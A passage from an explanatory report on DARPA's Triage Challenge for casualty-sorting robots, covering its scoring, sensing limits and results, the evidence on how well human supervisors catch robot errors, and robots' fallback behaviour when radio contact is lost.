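A second ranking sets the order of evacuation. Living casualties who do not respond at all come first, followed by those with abnormal speech and movement, then alert people who cannot walk. People who can walk and the dead are both in the last group. People wrote this order and the software only has to apply it, so the contest tests accuracy and does not address whether choosing the order is a value judgement.

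Under this system, it is especially dangerous for the software to treat a failed measurement as a sign of death. Unconscious and dead people both lie still and silent, and the robot may fail to detect the pulse or breath that distinguishes them. If the software then classifies an unconscious person as dead, it moves them from the first evacuation group to the last.

### What a robot can sense without touching anyone

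Ground robots in the contest had to stay at least two metres from every casualty, and drones between one and ten metres, depending on their weight. In *DARPA Triage Challenge* (2026), Jeremy Pamplin, the physician and retired army colonel who runs the contest, lists the methods teams used from those distances.

Position and movement are the easiest signs to observe. Software finds human shapes in the camera image and estimates each person's posture. To test responsiveness, the robot speaks to the casualty through a loudspeaker, records any reply, and may use a language model to judge whether the reply makes sense. The rules count speech as absent if the casualty makes no sound after two prompts. A deaf person or someone who does not speak the robot's language might fail this test. Cameras can also show open wounds, burns and missing limbs if the injured side is facing them.

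Heart rate is harder to measure. Each beat pushes blood into the skin and changes the skin's colour too slightly for the eye to notice, but a camera can detect the rhythm. Another method is to shine a laser on the forearm and measure the pulse from changes in the speckled pattern of reflected light. Cameras and radar can also measure the small chest movements of breathing.

In Tech Briefs' video about the contest, *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a competitor says that vital signs are very easy to calculate in a controlled environment but very difficult to calculate in the field without touching anyone. Ready-made software has mostly been trained on clean recordings, but a casualty may be moving, covered in dust or lying under a blanket.

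Medics also learn things by touch that these sensors cannot easily detect. Someone lying on a wound can look uninjured from two metres away, but a medic will often roll the casualty over and check the back for blood. Another competitor in the video says the robots do not do this, and that such wounds are among the hardest things to detect and the most important.

### Sorting without human confirmation

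The rules for the November 2026 final allowed less human help with triage than with driving. On every course, the software had to find people, assess them and assign them to groups without human help. Team members could not mark a person in an image, take a photograph for the software, or confirm or reject a category it proposed. During the tests of single skills, they could see where the software had located casualties but not how it had assessed them. These rules required more autonomy than the "full autonomy" of the Brisbane search experiment, in which an operator still checked every detection.

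Teams could steer their robots by hand, but the organisers timed how long they did so. They drew a line four feet (about 1.2 metres) from the control desk, and a supervisor who crossed it added at least one second to the team's driving time.

Every team also had to be able to take control in an emergency. If a robot came too close to a casualty, there was an emergency stop, after which an official could let the run continue. Hitting a casualty ended the run at once. Robots could not touch casualties or clear rubble, and medics gave all the treatment.

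DARPA tested whether robots could sort casualties without human approval in a setting where a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. A robot lost points if it classed a bleeding person as a routine case, but the wounds were simulated with make-up. A robot could still injure an actor by running into them, so the rules required a person to be ready to stop it.

### The four gates

The final began with four single-skill tests, which DARPA called gates. Each was worth up to 100 points, and the best team at each could win $12,500 if it met a minimum standard.

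| Gate | Task | Minimum standard for the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and locate | Find casualties within 15 minutes | 60% of casualties found, with the robots navigating by themselves 60% of the time |
| 2. Rapid triage | Sort casualties into the five groups within 5 minutes | 60% of groups correct |
| 3. Trauma assessment | Report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | 60% of evacuation priorities correct |
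| 4. Accurate vitals | Measure heart rate and breathing rate | Both rates correct for three casualties |

The first gate rewarded speed. A correct report earned points in proportion to the time left in the run, and a false alarm at the same moment lost half as many. Suppose a course has ten casualties and a team reports six of them three minutes into a 15-minute run. With 12 minutes left, the team earns 48 points out of a possible 100. Two false reports after six minutes would then lose it 6 points, leaving 42. With these weights, a team gains on average by reporting any shape with more than a one-in-three chance of being a casualty, at least until it reaches its limit on reports. That seems a sensible balance for a search.

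The second gate used much the same formula, but gave teams the casualties' positions in advance so that the score would depend only on sorting. The gate had a weakness as a safety test because the formula penalized all wrong answers equally. Calling a heavily bleeding person dead lowered the score no more than confusing the two non-urgent groups, though only the first mistake is likely to kill someone.

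In the third gate, speed did not count, and the score was the average of the accuracy figures for injuries, alertness and evacuation priority. In the fourth, heart rate readings had to be within 5 beats a minute of the true value and breathing rate readings within 3 breaths a minute. The robot could ask an actor to keep still for up to 30 seconds. Even so, the prize required correct readings for only three people, which suggests that DARPA expected this to be difficult.

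The 60% thresholds for accuracy and autonomy are easy to confuse. Software with 60% accuracy in the second gate may have put four casualties in ten into the wrong group. The autonomy threshold is based only on the share of a run in which nobody was driving, not on whether the robots did anything useful. To qualify for the runs with medics, a team had to be among the top four, have a working display for the medics, and keep its robots fully autonomous for at least 60% of each run in the first three gates. The crew could therefore drive for up to six minutes of a 15-minute run.

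### Runs with human medics

Drones entered the course first. Medics followed ten minutes after the start, carrying phones that showed where the robots had found casualties and which ones the software had rated urgent. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a preset time of death, and counted as treated if a medic arrived with enough time left to treat the injury.

The software also had to choose who would get the seats on the first evacuation vehicles, of which there were between 4 and 12. Every choice left somebody else behind, so this was the closest the contest came to letting a machine decide who goes first.

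DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights of the five measures in the score. In the invented example below, 20 casualties will die during the run unless a medic treats them.

| Measure | Maximum points | Result | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent casualties treated in time | 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 |
| Casualties located quickly | 25 | 60% of the possible score | 15 |
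| First sorting done quickly and correctly | 25 | 40% of the possible score | 10 |
| Evacuation priorities correct | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| Seats on the first vehicles filled correctly | 15 | 6 of 8 | 11.25 |
| Total | 100 | | 57 (rounded) |

The team received a 15-point bonus if its robots were autonomous for at least 60% of the run. The bonus would raise this score to 72. Suppose a second team had the same results, except that its medics treated all 20 urgent casualties and its crew drove the robots for half the run. It would earn 8 more points for the additional casualties treated but no bonus, and would lose 72 to 65.

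A bonus for autonomy makes sense for an agency trying to develop robots that need few operators. But DARPA says the grand prize goes to the team that saves the most lives, and the formula does not guarantee that. A fire service choosing between these two teams should prefer the second.

### The results of 2024 and 2025

The first event, in Georgia in autumn 2024, had three courses, which *DTC Challenge 1*, by the University of Maryland's RoboScout team, describes as a plane crash, a convoy ambush and a battlefield. Conditions were easy by later standards, with daylight and casualties who stayed still, well apart and in full view. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists DART first of eleven teams with 92.5 points and RoboScout third with 73. Thirteen of the 33 runs scored nothing.

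In 2025 the organisers added darkness, smoke, walking casualties and people partly hidden by rubble. The teams also worked with human medics for the first time. Nine teams took part. The table shows the four that placed highest in either year or won a team prize in 2026, apart from the newcomer Guardian Angel. The scoring changed between 2024 and 2025, so the columns are not comparable.

| Team | 2024 | 2025, plane crash | 2025, night ambush | 2026 final |
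|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 92.5 | 536 | 192 | Runner-up |
| RoboScout | 73 | 383 | 247 | Grand prize |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84 | 267 | 279 | No prize |
| UAS-DTU | 40.5 | 109 | 278 | First among self-funded teams |

The teams' ranking depended heavily on the scene. DART led by a wide margin at the plane crash but came fourth at the night ambush, where UAS-DTU scored more than twice as much as it had at the crash. The courses may have had different numbers of casualties, so the size of each change in score is hard to interpret, but the change in ranking suggests that a good result in one setting is weak evidence of performance in another.

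The points are also a poor measure of medical accuracy. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for 2025, a correct answer about severe bleeding earned four points and a wrong one lost two. Software that reported no severe bleeding in anyone would have gained points on this item if more than a third of the casualties were not bleeding severely. A team's total therefore does not show how many severely bleeding people its software missed, the number a medic would most want to know.

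### The November 2026 final

The final took place at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the championship scene as an open-air market just hit by a tornado, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, and others were slumped in cars, lying on the ground or walking about asking for help. RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robots.

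DARPA gave the runner-up, DART, $500,000. DART also won the gates for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, while RoboScout won the one for vital signs. So the team that was best at three of the four separate skills did not win when the robots had to work with medics. Medics may have been able to make better use of RoboScout's information, or the result may have been luck, because each team had only one run in the championship.

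DARPA's list of winners includes prizes but no scores, error counts or figures for the medics. If DARPA followed its own rules, though, DART's prizes mean that its robots found at least 60% of the casualties in the first gate and its software sorted people with at least 60% accuracy in the second. Those are meaningful achievements for machines that could not touch anyone or ask a person for help. But at exactly 60% accuracy, software that sorted all 54 people at the market would put about 22 in the wrong group. The true accuracy may be much higher, and a service thinking of buying such a system should ask for the figure.

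### How far simulated casualties can test triage

To make the scenes realistic, DARPA had make-up artists give the actors wounds and designers write a story for each casualty. The actors wore chest straps that measured their real heart and breathing rates, so that the organisers could check the robots' readings. This setup is a good test of whether a camera can measure a pulse, but a poorer test of whether software can recognise a dying person. A healthy actor can gasp on cue but cannot produce the racing pulse and cold, pale skin of someone who has lost a lot of blood.

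Hidden bleeding is a problem for the robots, and the answer key also misses it because DARPA defined severe bleeding by blood visible outside the body. A person with a ruptured spleen might have no blood on their clothes, and would then not count as a bleeding casualty in the first sorting. Software could therefore score 100% in the second gate without having to find such an injury.

The deaths were also simulated. The scenario's designers decided when each untreated casualty would die, and a medic who came in time always saved the person. In a real disaster, some people would die despite prompt treatment, and others would survive much longer than expected. The casualties' condition could not get worse during the first ten minutes, while the drones searched alone. This is a fair model of an emergency in which medics need ten minutes to arrive, but medics who are already present could spend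 that time treating people.

The teams had prepared thoroughly, rehearsing more than most fire services could. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, RoboScout rehearsed its own mass-casualty scenes with the university's medical school. The team's leader, Derek Paley, said there are "a million ways for a complex system like this to break".

### Predictions from real patients

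A parallel contest avoided the problem of healthy actors by using the records of real trauma patients. Teams wrote software to predict which patients would need a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion or an operation to control bleeding, within about four hours of reaching hospital. Such predictions are part of secondary triage, which follows the first sorting and continues on the way to hospital and after arrival. By then medics can attach sensors to the casualty, so the software can track changes in vital signs that may reveal hidden bleeding.

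Pamplin reports the 2025 results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the software's accuracy on patients who need the treatment and its accuracy on those who do not. Guessing would score 50%. In predicting who needed treatment to control bleeding, three of the nine teams exceeded 70% using vital signs alone, and none exceeded 80%. When the software also had injury details, laboratory results and the drugs given, four teams exceeded 70% and one exceeded 80%.

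Even 80% accuracy leaves many errors. Suppose 10 of 100 casualties need an intervention, and the software is right about 80% of those who need it and 80% of those who do not. It flags 8 of the 10 and misses 2, and it also flags 18 people who do not need the intervention. This list would be very useful to a medic with time to examine 26 people, but a medic who used it to decide whom not to examine would leave two people in danger.

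These results are from 2025, and the software may well have improved by the final, where a team called Disruptors won $1 million. The results also show how much the predictions depend on information that a robot two metres away does not have.

### How accurate are human medics?

People also make many mistakes in triage. *Does START Triage Work?* (Kahn, Schultz and colleagues, 2009) compared the triage groups responders assigned after a train crash with those supported by the patients' later hospital records. The two matched for only 66 of 148 patients, or 45%. Responders rated 79 patients as more urgent than they turned out to be and 3 as less urgent.

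A robot with 60% accuracy is not necessarily better than a human responder, because the study judged people by what happened later in hospital, while DARPA judged robots by whether they recognised the signs in a script. Almost all the responders' errors were on the side of caution, which wastes scarce care but leaves few seriously injured people waiting. A robot could put more casualties in the right category than the responders did and still be more dangerous, if most of its errors were wrongly rating people as able to wait.

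People also disagree with each other. The narrator of the Tech Briefs video calls triage decisions "highly variable between any two individuals", without giving a figure. Software has the advantage that the same program will usually reach the same answer from the same data. But it can repeat the same mistake for every casualty of a certain kind, whereas two medics with different habits may catch each other's errors. Because people disagree, designers also have to decide whose judgement the software should copy. Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, studies whether people are more willing to delegate difficult decisions to AI that is aligned with particular individuals.

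A fair comparison would have medics, robots, and medics with robots sort the same casualties under the same conditions. DARPA has collected some material for such a comparison. A photograph by Flacks (2026) in *DARPA Triage Challenge* shows a first responder assessing an actor at a March 2026 practice event, and the caption calls this a benchmark for the robots. But the published score tables for 2024 and 2025 compare the teams only with one another, so it is unknown how many of the simulated deaths medics would have prevented without robots.

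Until someone publishes that comparison, the evidence supports using robots to raise a casualty's priority more than to lower it. As with search reports, a false alarm wastes a trip, but if the robot wrongly labels someone as dead or able to wait, a medic may not arrive in time to catch the mistake. A service could let the software direct medics to urgent casualties without approval, and still require a medic to examine the others as soon as one is free. It could also have the software report "no pulse detected" instead of "deceased", so that the medic knows what the robot measured and can judge what it means.

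The medic's visit adds little delay when there are five casualties but a great deal when there are five hundred. At some point medics cannot reach everyone in time, and the robot's ranking will determine who waits, whether or not anyone approved it. The accuracy of the lower groups then matters most, but the contest's scores provide the least information about it.

### Robots that treat patients

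Sorting casualties saves lives only if somebody can treat them in time. A robot may correctly report that a person needs help within five minutes, but if the nearest medic is ten minutes away, the report won't help that person. This is the best argument for robots that can treat people as well as assess them, and DARPA has begun to look for such robots.

In May 2026 DARPA asked for "medicbots" that would link up to drag wounded soldiers to safety, inject life-saving drugs and form splints around broken limbs (Peck, 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*). Another DARPA programme, Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage, aims to build robots that find and stop bleeding inside the body. Neither of these development goals is evidence that a robot can do such things safely.

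The most ambitious project is an international contest in trauma surgery. DARPA's *Surgical* page describes $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist surgeons and eventually carry out complex operations by themselves. Teams must show that their robots can work alongside a human surgeon, perform critical surgical tasks independently and learn new tasks from a few examples. DARPA wants to provide "infinite" surgical capacity when there are too few surgeons, and expects civilian uses in remote areas and national emergencies.

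Treatment needs stronger evidence than triage, however the law classifies the software, because a medic can quickly correct a wrong triage label but cannot undo an injection or incision. The patient may also be allergic to the drug or have an injury the robot has not detected. Eide and Holt's proposed limits would let a robot only assist a person with clinical acts on the body. This would permit the first of DARPA's surgical goals but rule out independent surgery.

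Limits of that kind suit a hospital, where a surgeon is usually available, but they are harder to defend when someone is bleeding to death beyond the reach of any medic. The case for an exception is strongest for simple acts that a robot can check as it goes. For example, a robot that tightens a tourniquet on a heavily bleeding leg can see whether the bleeding has stopped, and a medic can release the strap later, although leaving it on too long can damage the limb. Opening an abdomen to look for a bleeding vessel meets neither condition, and a robot that failed partway through could leave the patient worse off than if it had never started.

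## Can a supervisor catch an error in time?

To catch a robot's errors before they do damage, a human supervisor has to approve or refuse the actions it proposes, and to notice when a robot working by itself has gone wrong and take control. People tend to blame the supervisor when an error gets through, so it matters whether anyone could have caught it in the time available.

### Approving an act and taking over

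When a robot must ask before pushing a door open, the operator sees the request on her screen and needs enough evidence to answer it, such as a picture of what is behind the door. Nothing prompts her to act if the robot may open doors without asking. If a casualty is lying behind the door, she has to be watching that robot at the right moment, realise what is about to happen and stop it before the door moves.

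| | Approving a proposed act | Noticing a fault and taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The robot waits, though the casualty may not be able to | The robot keeps going, so the operator has only until the harm occurs |
| Evidence | Pictures or readings that could show the proposal to be wrong | A sign of trouble, such as a robot that has stopped moving |
| Situation awareness | Enough to judge this one act | Where the robot is, what surrounds it and what it will do next |
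| Authority | Freedom to refuse | Permission to take control without asking a commander first |
| Typical failure | Approving out of habit | Noticing too late, or taking over badly |

### When alerts come faster than answers

Suppose four robots each send three alerts a minute, and a review takes 10 seconds. The operator receives 12 alerts a minute and can review 6, so the backlog grows by 6 a minute. After ten minutes, 60 alerts are waiting. If the operator reviews them in order, a casualty reported at that moment will go unseen for another ten minutes. If the operator spends two minutes freeing a stuck robot, 24 more alerts arrive in the meantime.

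Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026) explains that fan-out depends on how long a drone stays active and how long each interaction with it takes. In its example, each robot needs 10 seconds of attention in every 20, so one person can keep up with at most two robots, which leaves no time for anything else.

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rescue simulator in which one operator supervises six drones over a town. When the software detects a person with high confidence, the drone stops and waits for the operator to approve the detection. In an early version, operators felt so much pressure to answer the drones' alerts that they often missed important messages from software designed to help them.

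Barr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even experienced operators had difficulty with three or more drones in complex settings. Yet the participants in their own experiment thought they could manage nearly seven without help. The tasks were different, but a service should probably not rely on operators' own estimates when deciding how many robots to give each of them.

Checking what a group of drones finds is not getting easier as quickly as giving them instructions. In the simulations in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), one typed sentence was enough to plan routes for up to five drones. A typical mission sent back 37 images for a person to check, which would take about six minutes at 10 seconds an image. The median share of images that showed the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills.

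An overloaded operator can also catch up by checking less carefully. The operator in the example could handle all 12 alerts a minute by spending five seconds on each. But five seconds may only be enough time to read the software's conclusion and agree with it.

### Accepting wrong answers and ignoring right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can be strong when people are rushed. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, had 17 people look for targets from a simulated drone in virtual reality. A coloured marker showed whether the software classified each object as a target, and participants had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves. They knew the software could be wrong, but when the marker was wrong and the light was poor, they were right only 43.5% of the time on average, which is worse than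 guessing.

Adding reviewers did not help. Baker and colleagues combined the participants' answers into simulated teams of eight and took a majority vote. The teams were right 99% of the time when the marker was correct, but only 42.6% of the time when it was wrong. A majority vote improves accuracy when people make different mistakes, but here most participants had followed the same wrong marker. A rescue service could let a second reviewer see the picture without the software's verdict, although the experiment did not test this.

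Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Supervisors might likewise find a rescue robot's errors harder to catch after it has performed well for the first hour.

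*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, whereas many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check carefully. This suggests that a medic reviewing a robot's triage may be less prone to the bias than a firefighter judging a radar reading, which is not a normal part of a firefighter's job.

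The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A screen that lets the operator approve a robot's action with one tap but requires a written explanation for a refusal therefore encourages approval.

People can also ignore a correct alert. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests. Among the confirmed arrests that the software detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when it was withheld. The difference was not statistically significant. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite an alert.

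About 82% of the alerts in the trial were false, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt each new one. Blomberg and colleagues did not show, however, that this was why dispatchers ignored the correct alerts. A search robot that reports every possible victim could create the same problem. Its operator may dismiss a correct report even with enough time to look at all of them.

### Noticing that a robot has gone wrong

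Operators have had trouble understanding what is happening to their robots since the early days of rescue robotics. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues analysed 12 runs by the top three teams at a 2003 competition in Padua, Italy. They found just over 50 critical incidents, meaning situations in which the robot could have damaged itself, a victim or its surroundings. They attributed all of them to the operator's poor awareness of the robot and its surroundings.

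In about half of the incidents, the robot got caught on an obstacle. Operators sometimes realised this only because the video had stopped changing or because they could hear the motors straining. The two teams whose cameras could show part of the robot had 12 and 15 incidents, while the team with a 360-degree camera had 26. The robots also differed in how well they could move, so the cameras may not explain the whole difference.

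These operators misjudged what was happening even though they were driving their robots by hand. A supervisor who divides her attention between several robots will often know less. Even the researchers overlooked incidents when they studied the recordings afterwards. When two of them searched independently, only 71% of the incidents appeared on both lists.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* is the simulator study in which experienced operators improved coverage most. It also examined how people decide when to intervene. The 27 participants (11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators) watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same behaviour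 until they intervened.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced participants gave it time to free itself, which it sometimes could. But novices and intermediates often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, and in one scenario sent it into a narrow tunnel.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 participants gave ratings. A commander who chose the most confident volunteer to supervise the robots could easily pick the wrong person.

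The most worrying result came when the robot went back through an explored tunnel instead of taking the unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, even though they all had just one robot to watch and knew they were supposed to look for problems. This kind of error is harder to spot than a stuck robot because a robot that drives smoothly past an unsearched room looks as if it is working properly.

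An operator who notices a problem still has to take control, which takes longer if she has lost track of the situation. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness had faster initial reactions when alerted to take over. A ground robot can usually stop and wait while its operator catches up, but a drone in a strong wind may not be able to.

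Drones may also be harder to monitor than ground robots. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone. Participants reported lower awareness and a higher workload with the drone, where hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 on the ground for the vehicle. A service that knows how many ground robots one person can supervise should not assume they can supervise as many drones.

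### When approval is worth the wait

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can do more harm than good, because the robot's correct actions must also wait for approval. Requiring approval helps only if the errors caught would have done more harm than the delays and mistaken vetoes do together.

Suppose that each wrong action causes 0.2 deaths on average, as does each veto of a correct action. Suppose also that each wait for approval causes an average of 0.02 deaths, and that the reviewer vetoes 2% of correct actions. The table shows two invented cases.

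| For every 1,000 proposed acts | 5% are wrong; reviewer catches 60% | 20% are wrong; reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts caught | 30 | 180 |
| Lives saved by catching them | 6 | 36 |
| Lives lost to delay | 20 | 20 |
| Correct acts vetoed | 19 | 16 |
| Lives lost to those vetoes | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Overall effect of approval | 17.8 lives lost | 12.8 lives saved |

Most of the deaths caused by requiring approval come from delay. If waiting did no harm, approval would be worthwhile even in the 5% case, since it would save 6 lives and lose 3.8. A service can therefore reasonably require approval before a robot moves debris near someone who is stable, and drop the requirement for a simple act that must happen within a minute.

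The calculation also shows that an approval rule can stop being worthwhile as a robot improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but the delay stays the same. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of those errors, because people tend to miss things more often when they are rare, as airport screeners do with weapons in baggage.

Real reviewers may veto far more than 2% of correct acts. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward and showed them what they believed was an AI system's advice on drug doses. Each doctor saw six patients, and the researchers had made the advice unsafe for two of them. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe advice, or 92% counting those who asked for a second opinion. But they also said they would stop 29% of the safe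 advice.

With these figures (83% and 29%) in the 20% case, approval would save 33 lives but lose 20 to delay and 46 to wrong vetoes. The figure for wrong vetoes is probably too pessimistic for a hospital, where a doctor who rejects a safe dose can prescribe another that is just as good. If wrong vetoes did no harm, approval would save 33 lives and lose 20. A wrong veto may do almost no harm if a medic is beside the casualty, but it could do great harm if the robot is the only help available.

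The doctors also had advantages that a robot operator might lack. They were under no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and they had to choose their own dose before seeing the advice, which may have protected them from automation bias. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of half the doctors, who looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice but did not look back more at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew, so they might well have missed a subtler error.

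### Testing whether approval is real

A rule that operators must approve every act does not show that they catch errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with practical tests. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that the operator has been trained, while a practical test measures whether the operator detects bad outputs, intervenes when necessary and overrides them correctly.

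*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes classifying an AI system by what its reviewers actually do. If records show that they accept proposals reflexively, the system does not count as one in which people approve each act, even if its settings require approval. The paper is about banks, but its proposal suits rescue robots equally well.

Response times are the easiest evidence to collect. If an operator takes two seconds to approve a turn in a corridor and two seconds to approve lifting a beam off a casualty, she is probably not examining the beam. A long response time is weaker evidence that she was paying attention, because she may have been busy with something else.

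Rejection rates are informative only when the service knows roughly how often the robot is wrong. If 5% of its proposals are wrong and the operator rejects 1%, she catches at most a fifth of the errors. More rejections are not always better, as the intensive-care doctors showed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining rejection rates with reviews of individual cases, including the reasons for each rejection. A service could ask for these reasons after the mission, so that rejecting a proposal is no harder than approving it.

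The best way to test whether a supervisor catches errors is to plant some, because the tester then knows the right answer. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a wrong proposal, intercepting it before it takes effect and recording whether the reviewer noticed. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes a similar test already used at airports, in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener finds them.

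Errors planted to test an operator have to look real, because people easily spot artificial ones. The test also needs enough errors that a poor operator is unlikely to do well by luck. An operator who catches only 60% of errors has an 8% chance of catching five out of five, but less than a 1% chance of catching at least 18 out of 20. Some errors should come late in a shift, when the operator's performance may have declined. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time to prevent such a decline, although researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time. Rescue services should plant errors in exercises rather than live missions, where a false casualty could distract the operator from a real one.

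To test whether an operator can take over, a trainer has to plant faults instead of proposals. During an exercise, the trainer could freeze one robot without warning or make another skip a room. The service can then measure how long the operator takes to notice, how long she takes to respond, and whether her response helps. The skipped room is the more important test, because the tunnel study suggests that many operators would miss it.

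### Better screens and fewer approvals

Defenders of human supervision can reply that many of these failures come from bad design. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Barr and colleagues, who added software that ranked the drones' alerts and suggested what the operator should do next. With the software, operators searched 26.2% more of the area and found 20% more targets, though the increase in targets was only just statistically significant. They reported about the same workload. Operators also followed most of the advice, so if the software ranked a real casualty last, they might not look there in time.

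Some other improvements have made people feel better informed, but studies of them haven't shown that people catch more errors. Wang and colleagues gave participants a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. Participants reported better situation awareness and no extra workload, even with the screens switched off. But these were self-ratings, and according to an earlier comparison the researchers cite, the rating scale reflects confidence more than accurate knowledge. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result for software that operates a computer. In its final study, people found errors faster and felt more confident with a clearer display of the software's assumptions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

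Reducing delay is still worthwhile. In the 20% case above, halving the harm from delay would raise the number of lives saved from 12.8 to 22.8, even if the reviewer became no more accurate.

Most participants in the tunnel study, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. Such requests work only for faults the robot can detect, so a robot that has wrongly decided to skip a room will not ask for help.

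The more radical fix is to require approval only for the most serious actions. Suppose the four robots in the first example stop sending routine requests, and each sends one serious request every two minutes. The operator then gets two requests a minute. She can spend 25 seconds on each, two and a half times as long as before, and still have 10 seconds a minute to watch the robots.

Some evidence supports this approach, though none yet comes from real rescues. *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (2026) simulated drones that watch for wildfires. When a person had to approve public alerts, 6% of the alerts were false, compared with 22% for a similar system without this rule, and detection took less than 5% longer. A real reviewer could be slower or less accurate than the simulation allowed for. The intensive-care study tested real doctors, who caught most of the unsafe advice when they had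 only six decisions to make and as much time as they wanted.

The service has to decide which acts need an operator's approval by their consequences, not by the robot's confidence, because a robot that requests approval only when its confidence is low will never request it for mistakes it makes with high confidence. If nearly all the remaining requests are correct, operators may slip back into approving them out of habit. Regular exercises with planted errors would give them practice at rejecting requests.

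Asking the operator for fewer approvals would help less with takeover. The operator would have more time to watch, but most people in the tunnel study didn't notice that the robot had chosen a bad route, even though they had nothing else to do. When a mistake looks like normal driving, having a second robot or crew search the same rooms independently is probably a better safeguard than a more attentive supervisor.

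## What should a robot do when it loses contact?

Once the link to a robot fails, even an attentive supervisor cannot approve or stop its actions. The robot then follows whatever its designers or operator set up beforehand. No single setting is safe everywhere, because a behaviour that protects people in one building can block the way out of another.

### Why links fail

Solid materials, especially metal, weaken radio signals. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) lists tunnels, shielded rooms and thick steel-reinforced concrete among the places where keeping a stable link can be impossible. A collapsed building contains much of the same concrete and steel, jumbled together, so the signal can change abruptly. *CERBERUS* (2022), about a team in DARPA's underground contest, cites a finding that moving a robot a few centimetres can greatly change the signal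 it receives. Two radios close together can even have a worse connection than two further apart.

Smoke blocks a camera's view but has little effect on ordinary radio signals, so an operator may have a working connection and no usable picture. Reactor buildings are the hardest case because their thick walls stop radio signals as well as radiation. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot, could not receive wireless signals inside them, so its operators had to use a cable.

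A robot is most likely to lose contact with its operators deep inside a structure, which is also where it is most likely to find someone nobody else has reached. If a rule requires approval before the robot moves debris off that person, the robot is prohibited from moving it while contact is lost, whether or not whoever wrote the rule intended that.

Approving a robot's actions also requires a better connection than recalling it. An operator needs clear pictures to judge whether a beam is safe to lift, but an order to come back takes only a few bytes. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* describes a slow, long-range backup radio that helped the operator recall robots that had left the main network. A service can therefore still recall a robot when the connection is too poor to approve its actions.

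### Six fallback behaviours

Underground links often drop and come back, so designers first have to decide how long a silence must last before the robot treats the link as lost. If the robot reacts to every two-second dropout, it will hardly get anywhere, but if it ignores ten minutes of silence, it may spend that time driving towards a crew. Once the limit passes, the robot has six main options.

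| Behaviour | When it is safe | When it endangers people |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground robot is on a firm floor, away from exits | It blocks a corridor or staircase that people need to escape |
| Hover | The dropout is short, the air calm and the battery full | Its noise drowns out a victim's voice, or its battery runs out above people |
| Land | The ground below is clear and level | A casualty is lying there, or ambulances need the road |
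| Return along the known path | Nothing on the path has changed | A helicopter has arrived, or a crew is now on the stairs |
| Wait at the last point of contact | The point is close and out of the way | The point is a doorway that crews are using |
| Finish the assigned task | The task is only to look, and it has a time limit | Conditions have changed, or a casualty needs help sooner |

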